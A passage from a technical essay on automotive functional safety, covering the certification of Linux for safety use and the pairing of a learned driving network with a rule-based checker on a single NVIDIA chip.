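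Separate virtual machines would confine damage to the entertainment system. A shared kernel counts as partitioning software, so it has to meet the highest ASIL of the programs it separates. A carmaker can try to show that the kernel meets that level, or add a mechanism outside the kernel to enforce the separation.

### Reusing software written for other purposes

ISO 26262 has a procedure for qualifying existing software components. ISO/PAS 8926 adds a framework for components that are too complex, or whose history is too uncertain, for that procedure to be enough. ISO put the final draft to a vote in autumn 2023, and Red Hat cites the published version as ISO/PAS 8926:2024.

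Under ISO's final draft, developers first classify the component by two criteria:

- **Provenance** covers where the software comes from and how its makers developed it. The most favourable class, P1, requires evidence of a development process based on a suitable standard, such as the aviation standard DO-178C.
- **Complexity** is how hard the software is to understand and verify. Developers choose their own measures, such as the number of lines or of independent paths through the code, and justify the choice.

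The reasoning is that an uncertain history makes systematic faults more likely, and complexity makes them harder to find. Developers then analyse how the component would affect the safety of the new system. For "Class II" components, they must also evaluate whether the component is suitable and verify how the system uses it. They must leave out unused functions or show that they do no harm, and show that unintended behaviour is absent or poses a sufficiently low risk.

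Every claim applies only to a specific version and configuration. The draft also lets each organisation set its own upper limit on complexity, beyond which reuse becomes unmanageable and is "not recommended". It therefore does not settle whether Linux is acceptable, though a sceptic could argue that Linux exceeds any sensible limit.

### Certifying Linux for a defined use

Red Hat announced in May 2025 that exida had certified its In-Vehicle Operating System to ASIL B. The system was certified as a safety element out of context, so the integrator still has to check the assumptions behind the certificate. exida had previously certified the system's mathematics library and its support for mixed criticality, the latter according to exida's *Red Hat Reaches Key Milestone in Push to Functional Safety Certification* (2025).

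The Red Hat data sheet describes a "tailored approach" that uses Part 6 of ISO 26262 as an assessment framework and follows ISO/PAS 8926. The certified scope includes the parts of the kernel that manage memory, processes, files, networks and timers, and the drivers in the kernel's source tree. It also includes some system tools and selected functions from the standard C library.

Red Hat holds different parts of the kernel to different requirements. Code that ASIL B programs use, or that supports the separation, has to qualify for ASIL B. For the remaining code, engineers have to show that it does not interfere with the ASIL B functions. They use several methods:

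- They remove code that the car does not need.
- They enable run-time checks for memory corruption and inject faults to test whether the checks work.
- They "fuzz" every system call that QM programs can make, which means sending the kernel large numbers of random or malformed requests. A special build of the kernel detects memory errors during these tests.
- They measure delays in the critical programs while a test suite puts the QM side under stress.

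Fuzzing can find bugs like the one in the USB example if the tests also vary the contents of the stick. But like any testing, it only samples the possible inputs. An external ASIL B watchdog is a final safeguard.

The certificate comes with conditions. Developers may use only the certified functions in safety programs and must build those programs with Red Hat's qualified compiler. The carmaker must install Red Hat's signed packages instead of compiling the system from source. Suppliers who add their own drivers must certify them to ASIL B or higher. The data sheet lists two supported chips, but only one, the Renesas R-Car S4, is within the safety scope.

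Red Hat's *Pioneering efficient automotive mixed-criticality software design* (2025) describes a demonstration with the supplier Vector. A load generator slows a driver-assistance program when both run as safety programs, but has no effect when the load generator runs in the QM partition. This is useful evidence that the resource limits work, but the load generator only uses a lot of processor time, so the demonstration does not show what happens when a QM program triggers a kernel bug.

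Outsiders can examine only part of the evidence. *It's raining Linux certifications :)* (Sherwood, 2025), a mailing-list post by Paul Sherwood of the software company Codethink, links to exida's certificate and assessment. But according to CentOS, only customers receive the safety documents, which impose further restrictions. exida's role also deserves some caution, because Red Hat says the two companies developed the certification approach together.

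In May 2026, *Nissan selects Red Hat platform for next-generation SDV architecture* (Vimal, 2026) reported that Nissan had chosen the system for its next central computer. Red Hat said only that the joint project included an "evaluation" of it. Work on a second version was already under way, and Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!* announced a qualified Rust compiler for that version. Rust prevents many memory errors in programs written in it, which helps with new safety programs but does not remove errors from the existing kernel.

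### Checking Linux from outside

Elektrobit's EB corbos Linux for Safety Applications runs the safety program on Linux in one virtual machine and ordinary programs in others. A supervisor in the hypervisor layer checks what the Linux kernel does to the safety program, so the product does not rely on the kernel being correct.

The main change is that the kernel loses its right to write to the safety program's memory or execute code there. Schlosser lists the supervisor's checks, which for a camera program might work as follows:

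1. When Linux starts the program, the supervisor checks that it does so properly.
2. The program asks for a new image, and the kernel tries to copy one into the program's buffer. The supervisor recognises this as a legitimate access and allows it.
3. The file-system bug makes the kernel write to the program's data. The program never requested this, so the supervisor prevents the write and reports an error.
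4. When the kernel switches the core to another program, it saves the camera program's register values and later restores them. The supervisor checks these changes too, because a wrong value could make the program continue in the wrong place.

Elektrobit built a demonstration around a video stream. When testers injected an invalid image, the safety program detected it, displayed a red indicator and shut the system down. When they made the kernel access forbidden memory, the supervisor detected it and signalled an external computer.

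The supervisor cannot guarantee that Linux provides the services a program needs. If the kernel gives the camera program no processor time, the program's memory stays intact but the image freezes. The kernel could also copy an old image into the correct buffer, which would look like a legitimate write. The safety program therefore needs its own checks, such as a counter in each image, and something outside Linux has to detect if the program stops. As with E-Gas, the usual response is to switch the function off, so this approach cannot be used for functions that have to keep working.

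The inspection company TÜV Nord gave the concept a positive technical assessment in 2024 for ASIL B and for SIL 2, a level in the industrial standard IEC 61508. Flaherty, in *Functional safety assessment for open source automotive Linux*, reports that Elektrobit developed the product with Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux. In November 2024, TÜV SÜD, another inspection company, certified the base of the hypervisor to ASIL B. Electronics Maker described this as a step towards full certification, so the Linux product itself did not yet have a certificate. Elektrobit's *EB corbos Linux for automotive* cites a "technical assessment feasibility report" in a footnote to support the ASIL B claim.

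| | Red Hat | Elektrobit |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the Linux kernel | Certified for a defined use | Untrusted |
| Other software that must meet the standard | Selected libraries and tools, safety program | Hypervisor, supervisor, libraries, safety program |
| Result | ASIL B certificate from exida (2025) | Positive assessment for ASIL B from TÜV Nord (2024); ASIL B certificate from TÜV SÜD for the hypervisor's base |
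| If the kernel writes to the safety program's data | Run-time checks may detect it | The supervisor should prevent it |
| If the kernel stops | The external watchdog reacts | An outside monitor has to bring about a safe state |
| Announced use | Nissan is evaluating it (2026) | Integration into Mobileye's self-driving system |

Elektrobit's argument about memory is easier to check, because it depends on a hypervisor and a supervisor instead of a large part of the kernel. Red Hat has the stronger formal result, since exida certified the operating system as a whole for its defined use. Neither approach guarantees that the safety function stays available after a kernel failure.

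### AUTOSAR Adaptive and the step to ASIL D

The Adaptive Platform, AUTOSAR's second software architecture, is intended for powerful processors and for programs that carmakers can add or update after sale. One of its goals is to run programs rated from QM to ASIL D "within one partition" with freedom from interference. "Partition" here appears to mean a whole operating system with its programs, such as one virtual machine. Each program runs as a separate process, and platform services start the programs, monitor their timing and order of execution, and respond to failures.

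AUTOSAR does not supply the operating system that has to keep the processes apart. It requires one with certain standard programming interfaces and support for process isolation, which Linux can provide. But the consortium calls its platforms "not a complete safe solution", and several parts of the safety argument remain with the carmaker and its suppliers:

- Separation between partitions, for example between driver assistance and an entertainment system, is outside the Adaptive Platform's scope.
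- Secure start-up happens below the platform, so the integrator has to verify each partition's software before starting it.
- Some of the platform's functions reserve memory while a program is running, which ISO 26262 discourages in safety software. Suppliers have to handle failed requests and either know the longest possible delay or use a watchdog to catch delays.
- The processor may not meet ASIL D. AUTOSAR notes that powerful chips did not always reach that level when it first defined the platform.

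The weakest shared layer therefore limits the rating. In the demonstration with Red Hat, Vector's Adaptive software supports programs up to ASIL D, but the Linux kernel underneath is certified only to ASIL B. An ASIL D program that relied on this kernel for memory protection would not have enough evidence for its rating. CentOS shows the first version of Red Hat's system beside a second virtual machine running an ASIL D operating system, which avoids the problem.

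ASIL decomposition is another option. AUTOSAR describes two possible arrangements, one with two driving computers at ASIL B(D) and the other with a driving computer at QM(D) and a separate safety computer at ASIL D(D). If both B(D) computers run the same Linux kernel, one kernel bug could stop both, so the second arrangement is easier to justify.

### Can anyone show that Linux is safe?

Schlosser argues that engineers cannot realistically demonstrate the functional safety of Linux with common methods. Its developers did not design it to handle malfunctions in a vehicle, and the software around the kernel is even less suited to this. Although Elektrobit sells the alternative, checking Linux from outside, the objection has merit. Under ISO 26262, developers should derive code from safety requirements and then verify it against them, but for Linux, someone has to write many of those requirements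 years after the code.

Testing cannot fully replace that process. Suppose engineers run 100 test computers for six weeks, about 100,000 hours in total, without a dangerous kernel failure. They can then be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3 per 100,000 hours. At that upper limit, a million cars driven an hour a day would still have almost 11,000 failures a year. Fuzzing stresses the kernel much more than normal driving does, so the real rate may be far lower, but the test does not show by how much.

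Red Hat implicitly accepts that the usual methods are not enough by calling its own approach novel. It claims only that selected functions of one configuration are suitable for ASIL B on specified hardware, not that Linux as a whole is safe. In Red Hat's announcement, exida's Jonathan Moore said the project had shown that an open-source operating system can "more than satisfy" ISO 26262's integrity requirements. exida issued the certificate, so Moore was stating its conclusion, not giving independent support for it. Open source does have an advantage here, however. Schlosser acknowledges that public code attracts close examination and leads people to report more security flaws than they do in closed software.

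Updates are a problem for both approaches. Sherwood (2026) points out in *5 Ways Automakers Lose Control of Software* that the carmaker's ability to deliver patches erodes more than the chip does over a car's 20 years on the road. But every kernel patch changes the version a certificate covers. Red Hat (2025) therefore builds recertification into its development process. Its current system uses kernel 5.14, from 2021, with many later changes added, so engineers do not have to assess an entirely new kernel each time.

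Elektrobit can adopt a newer kernel without assessing its code for safety. In a preview of a 2024 conference talk on the design, Fraunhofer describes this as separating the kernel's life cycle from that of the safety software. The carmaker still has to test the combination. If a new kernel saves registers or copies data in a way the supervisor does not recognise, the supervisor may reject legitimate operations and shut down a working camera.

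## A learned driving function and its checker in one vehicle

Elektrobit's supervisor can check the Linux kernel because engineers can list which memory writes are legitimate, but nobody can write a similar list for driving through a city. Carmakers increasingly leave the driving to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs resemble good examples. No line of code in the finished network corresponds to "stop for pedestrians", so engineers cannot review it as they would review a brake controller. One answer is to let the network propose how to drive and have more conventional software check the proposal.

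Mercedes-Benz and the chipmaker NVIDIA built a system of this kind, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, which first appeared in the CLA saloon. It follows the navigation route through city traffic, including junctions and traffic lights. *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (Ashby, 2026) reports that Germany's vehicle authority approved the system in November 2026. It is an SAE Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it and remains responsible. According to Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO*, it is due to launch in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. The version already on sale in China, which Mercedes-Benz developed with another partner, Momenta, may work differently.

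### Two stacks on one chip

A driving "stack" is the chain of software from sensor data to driving decision. NVIDIA runs two in parallel in the CLA. The end-to-end stack does the core driving. It uses one large network to turn sensor data into a trajectory, which is a path and a speed for the next few seconds. In the classical stack, separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route around them. NVIDIA describes this stack as safety-certified and uses it to provide redundancy and guardrails.

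Accounts differ on how the car uses the two results:

- TechInformed quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler stack when confidence is low.
- Ars Technica's *Hands off! An on-the-road demo of Mercedes’ advanced new driver assist* describes a rules-based guardrail that should catch a mistake in the network's trajectory before the car drives it.
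- VideoToBlog's *Navigating San Francisco*, a machine-made text based on an NVIDIA video, has both stacks proposing trajectories and a final module choosing between them on safety and comfort.

The evaluator, the module that weighs comfort against safety, and the rule-based veto may be parts of one mechanism, but they would fail in different ways. If the evaluator relies on the network's own confidence, it will miss errors the network makes with high confidence. The module that weighs comfort against safety might choose a smooth but risky trajectory over a jerky, safe one. A veto based on fixed rules avoids both problems, provided the rules are good and the software applying them has accurate information about what is on the road.

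The stacks share most of their hardware. Mercedes-Benz lists ten cameras, five radar sensors and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which all feed one computer. Ali Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, told Quartz that the car uses a single Orin chip. The CLA has three other main computers, according to Ars Technica, but perception and path planning run on Orin.

Independent assessors rated that chip ASIL D for systematic faults and ASIL B for random hardware faults, according to NVIDIA's safety report. They also judged that the chip and its circuit board together meet ASIL D, but that was a concept assessment, which examines a design rather than a finished product. The chip's operating system, DriveOS, has an ASIL D certificate, and NVIDIA's *In-Vehicle Computing for Autonomous Vehicles* lists a hypervisor for isolating workloads.

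NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz describe this isolation only in general terms, without explaining whether the two stacks have separate virtual machines or how they divide the graphics processor (GPU). Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* claims redundancy across "sensing, planning and execution". Redundant planning is plausible because the two stacks plan differently. Redundant execution is harder to accept on a single chip, because both stacks stop if the chip loses power.

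### Keeping the network away from the checker

A hypothetical design illustrates what the separation would have to achieve. In it, the network delivers a trajectory every 100 milliseconds, and the checker has 20 milliseconds to accept or reject it.

1. **Cores.** The hypervisor gives the checker its own virtual machine and cores. A separate microcontroller would be safer, since it has its own clock and memory, but it is too slow to interpret ten camera images. It would have to work from a list of objects that the main chip sends it, and it would inherit any mistake in that list.
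2. **Accelerator memory.** The network runs mainly on the GPU, so an input/output memory management unit has to confine the network's GPU jobs to the network's own memory. If the checker uses the same GPU, each program needs its own address table inside it. The driver that loads those tables then becomes partitioning software and has to meet the checker's ASIL.
3. **Handover.** The network writes its trajectory into a shared buffer. The checker copies the trajectory into private memory before examining it, and passes on only that copy. If it examined the buffer directly, the network could overwrite an approved trajectory just before the car used it.
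4. **Time limits.** The checker does not wait for the network. If no new trajectory arrives in time, it switches to a plan from the classical software, or slows the car and alerts the driver.
5. **Path to the actuators.** Only the checker's virtual machine can send commands to the steering and brake controllers, and it adds end-to-end protection to them. The network has no access to that connection, so it cannot bypass a rejection.

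NVIDIA announced something similar for robotaxis in Halos OS, whose core is the successor to DriveOS. Its hypervisor isolates safety-critical functions so that failures elsewhere cannot affect the vehicle's controls, and it comes with a scheduler for predictable timing. The company does not describe how the system confines accelerator memory or limits the length of GPU jobs.

### Sharing a graphics processor

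When a program submits a job to a GPU, such as one layer of a neural network, the GPU spreads the work over groups of simple arithmetic units, thousands in total. An operating system can take a processor core away from a program at almost any moment, but it has much less control over a GPU. *Hummingbird* (2026) points out that most NVIDIA GPUs don't let users interrupt a job after submitting it. The hardware schedules the work according to priorities and unpublished rules.

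When several processes use an NVIDIA embedded GPU, the standard driver makes them take turns. *GCAPS* (2024) presents what its authors believe is the first formal analysis of the longest response time under this scheme. It also presents a modified driver that lets an urgent process interrupt the others.

Suppose the checker needs the GPU for 5 milliseconds to detect obstacles. Three other programs also need it, and one of them has a job that takes 40 milliseconds.

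| How the programs share the GPU | Longest time until the checker's job is done |
|---|---|
| The 40 ms job runs to its end first | 45 ms |
| All four programs take turns of 2 ms | 23 ms |
| The checker interrupts the others | 5 ms, plus the time to switch |

If the checker runs in turns, it needs three (2 + 2 + 1 ms) and may wait 6 ms before each, so it may take 23 ms to finish. Only the last arrangement meets the 20 ms limit.

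*Unleashing the Power of Preemptive Priority-based Scheduling for Real-Time GPU Tasks* (2024) reports tests of such priorities on two small NVIDIA boards, one of which has a smaller chip related to the CLA's. Response times were unpredictable when nothing managed the GPU, but were much steadier for urgent tasks when they could interrupt other tasks. Each test lasted 30 seconds, so it could easily have missed a rare long delay.

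Developers can also divide the GPU in space, so that each program has its own arithmetic units. According to *Hummingbird*, NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service isolates programs poorly, while its Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware more strictly but cannot adjust the shares as demand changes. NVIDIA's "green contexts" reserve arithmetic units but not the channels to memory, as *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) notes, so a program with its own units may still have to wait for data.

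Dividing a GPU can still be useful despite these gaps. *VUDA* (2026) describes a way to split a GPU between graphics and computing work. In tests on three GPU platforms, a suitable split met response-time targets that were missed when both ran at once without one. This matters for future cars because NVIDIA designed Thor, the chip after Orin, to run driving and entertainment together. But a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Can ‘Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature‘ used for Jetson AGX Thor* described MIG on AGX Thor as "not fully enabled" and promised it for a later release.

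Orin has two other kinds of accelerator, so a carmaker could run the network on the GPU and the checker's obstacle detection on one of those. The checker would then never wait for a GPU job to finish. But the network and the checker would still fetch data from the same main memory, and the budgets that limit a core's memory traffic do not cover the GPU.

### A healthy network can still be dangerous

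With perfect separation, the network cannot access the checker's memory, delay the checker's work or control the brakes directly. Freedom from interference is complete, but the network may still output a proposed path that would hit a cyclist.

*MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (La Rocco, October 2026) describes a test ride through the city centre. The car coped with manoeuvring lorries, cargo bikes and roadworks without the driver having to step in, but on one right turn it moved briskly enough that a cyclist had to swerve slightly around it. Nothing in the account points to a broken part or a software crash. The car may have judged the gap differently from the cyclist, and any check the classical stack made did not prevent the turn.

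ISO 21448, not ISO 26262, covers such hazards, which arise because the intended function is not good enough or because people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Its field is called safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. Three problems with the same driving network illustrate the boundary:

| Problem | Standard | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A stray write changes one of the network's weights | ISO 26262 | Memory partitions, checksums over the weights |
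| The network overlooks cyclists in low sun | ISO 21448 | More training data, another type of sensor, a limit on when the system may drive |
| The driver stops watching the road | ISO 21448 | A camera that monitors the driver |

Under ISO 21448, developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They improve the function or restrict its use to deal with the known hazardous situations, and they test widely to find the unknown ones. NVIDIA's Xinzhou Wu told Quartz that the company runs a million simulated tests a day, covering 100,000 different scenarios. These tests help, but they include only situations that someone recorded or thought to generate, so developers can infer little from the number of tests about how many hazardous situations are still missing.

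ISO/PAS 8800:2024 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It addresses both inadequate outputs from AI components and software or hardware faults in them, and it extends the safety argument to training and test data. A gap in that data, such as a training set with hardly any cargo bikes, is much like a missing requirement in ordinary software, and code review will not reveal it.

### Machine learning in the third edition

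Developers can apply Part 6 of ISO 26262 to the program that runs a neural network, but they can hardly apply it to the weights, because the network has no units with separate requirements to test.

According to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), the new edition is expected to tailor Part 6 to machine learning, include guidelines for handling training data, and expand Annex C with material on configuring machine learning. In the current Part 6, Annex C covers configuration and calibration data, the values that change what software does without changing its code. A learned function's weights fit this description, but they differ from an engine controller's calibration values, which number perhaps in the thousands and each have a meaning that an engineer can explain.

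UL, a testing and certification company, published these expectations in January 2024, when work on the edition had barely begun, so they describe a plan rather than a draft. At the time, Ward was asking how to keep ISO 26262 aligned with new AI standards in such a fast-moving field. The new edition could do this by referring to ISO/PAS 8800 for most of the detail and adding little of its own. Whether or not it does, a developer will probably still need ISO 21448 for cases where a network gives wrong outputs even though it has no fault.

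### When one cause blinds both

A checker is most valuable if it catches the network's mistakes for reasons of its own. The following figures are invented. The network makes an unsafe proposal once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the checker misses one unsafe proposal in 1,000. If the misses are independent of what caused the proposal, an unsafe trajectory reaches the wheels at a rate of

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million hours.

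Now suppose that 5% of the unsafe proposals come from a sensor fault that also blinds the checker, for example a film of dirt that hides a pedestrian from the front cameras. The checker misses all of these. The other 95% it still catches at the old rate. With λ for the rate of unsafe proposals, c for the share with a common cause and m for the share of the others that the checker misses, the rate becomes

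λ × (c + (1 − c) × m) = 0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000051 per hour,

or about once in 196,000 hours. That is 51 times as often. If a million cars each used the system for an hour a day, the number of unsafe trajectories would rise from about 37 a year to about 1,860.

Even if the checker missed only one ordinary mistake in 10,000, the rate of unsafe trajectories would fall by less than 2%, because nearly all the remaining cases come from the shared sensor. Reducing the share of unsafe proposals that have a common cause from 5% to 0.5% would cut the rate by a factor of about 8.5. The rate would stay below twice the figure for independent failures only if no more than about one unsafe proposal in 1,000 had a common cause. Few developers could demonstrate that for two programs that use the same cameras.

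Neither program disturbs the other in this example, so they have freedom from interference but lack independence. In the CLA, radar should reduce the overlap, since dirt or low sun can blind a camera without affecting the radar. But this helps only if the checker brakes for objects that only the radar detects, and such a checker will sometimes brake for a metal sign above the road.

Training may be another common cause of failure. NVIDIA's safety report describes perception software that combines traditional signal processing with deep learning and uses more than 20 neural networks. VideoToBlog also mentions training data for the classical stack's perception and prediction. So even if that stack's rules are conventional, its pedestrian detection has been trained on examples. If both stacks were trained on recordings from the same fleet, they may well miss the same rare objects.

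At Level 2, the driver is a further check who does not rely on the car's cameras. Dirt on a camera does not affect the driver's view, although fog does. Kani told Quartz that a Level 2 car is in effect telling its driver "you cannot trust me". Drivers find that warning harder to take seriously with each uneventful month, so they may be least attentive when the other two layers fail together.

### Can a simple checker judge a complex driver?

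The case for simple checkers is that recognising a bad plan is often easier than making a good one. For example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h, and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 25 metres ahead. The network outputs a plan to continue for half a second and then brake at 6 m/s². The car would cover 7 metres before braking and 16 while braking, so it would stop 2 metres short of the pedestrian. If the plan were to wait a full second before braking, the car would need 30 metres and would hit the pedestrian. A few lines of code can distinguish these plans, however large the network is, and engineers can develop those lines to a high ASIL. NVIDIA makes this argument for its rule-based functions, which it designs to stay within defined bounds.

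The calculation depends on knowing that the pedestrian is there and will stay there. Moving traffic also requires assumptions about other people. Suppose the car is following another at 100 km/h and reacts within half a second. If the checker assumes that both cars can brake at 8 m/s², it requires a gap of 14 metres. If it instead assumes that its own car can manage only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it requires 62 metres. NVIDIA's safety report lists IEEE 2846, a standard on such assumptions, among those the company contributes to. Agreement on the numbers would make checkers more consistent, but someone would still have to choose between a checker that accepts short gaps and one that rejects gaps common in ordinary traffic.

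City driving also requires manoeuvres that break simple rules. During Quartz's ride in San Francisco, a delivery van blocked the lane while a bus approached and pedestrians crossed. The car waited, then moved left around the van. A checker that forbids entering the oncoming lane would have left the car stuck, while one that allows it has to predict what the bus and the pedestrians will do. Each such exception makes the checker more like the driving function it is supposed to check. Magnus Östberg, Mercedes-Benz's chief software officer, told Ars Technica that the company's driving software is "no longer on a rule-based stack". If rules were too limited to drive well in cities, they may also miss some bad decisions there. The E-Gas check is simpler because it compares one torque with one limit.

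Needless rejections are themselves dangerous. At ten trajectories a second, the checker makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If it wrongly rejects one trajectory in a million, the car brakes or changes its plan for no reason about once every 28 hours, perhaps with a lorry close behind. Engineers can require several rejections in a row before the car reacts, as in E-Gas, but this also delays its response to a real pedestrian.

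The most defensible claim is probably that a simple checker can enforce a few physical limits, such as stopping distance and maximum steering rate, and that engineers can verify this. The checker cannot show that the network drives well, so a carmaker that claims this needs evidence about the network itself.

The car also needs a fallback for when the checker rejects the network's output. At Level 2, NVIDIA says its approach is to detect the failure and return control to the driver. From Level 3 upwards, the system has to keep driving, so the fallback must handle whatever situation the network got the car into. Kani said that Level 4 would take more computing power than one Orin and more redundant sensors, including lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Soares, in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, describes a car designed for Level 4 that also runs both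 stacks in parallel. NVIDIA's reference design for such cars has two Thor computers. A second computer can keep driving if the first one fails, and lidar should reduce the share of mistakes with a common cause. But if the classical stack cannot plan its own path around the delivery van, the car can only stop and wait behind it.
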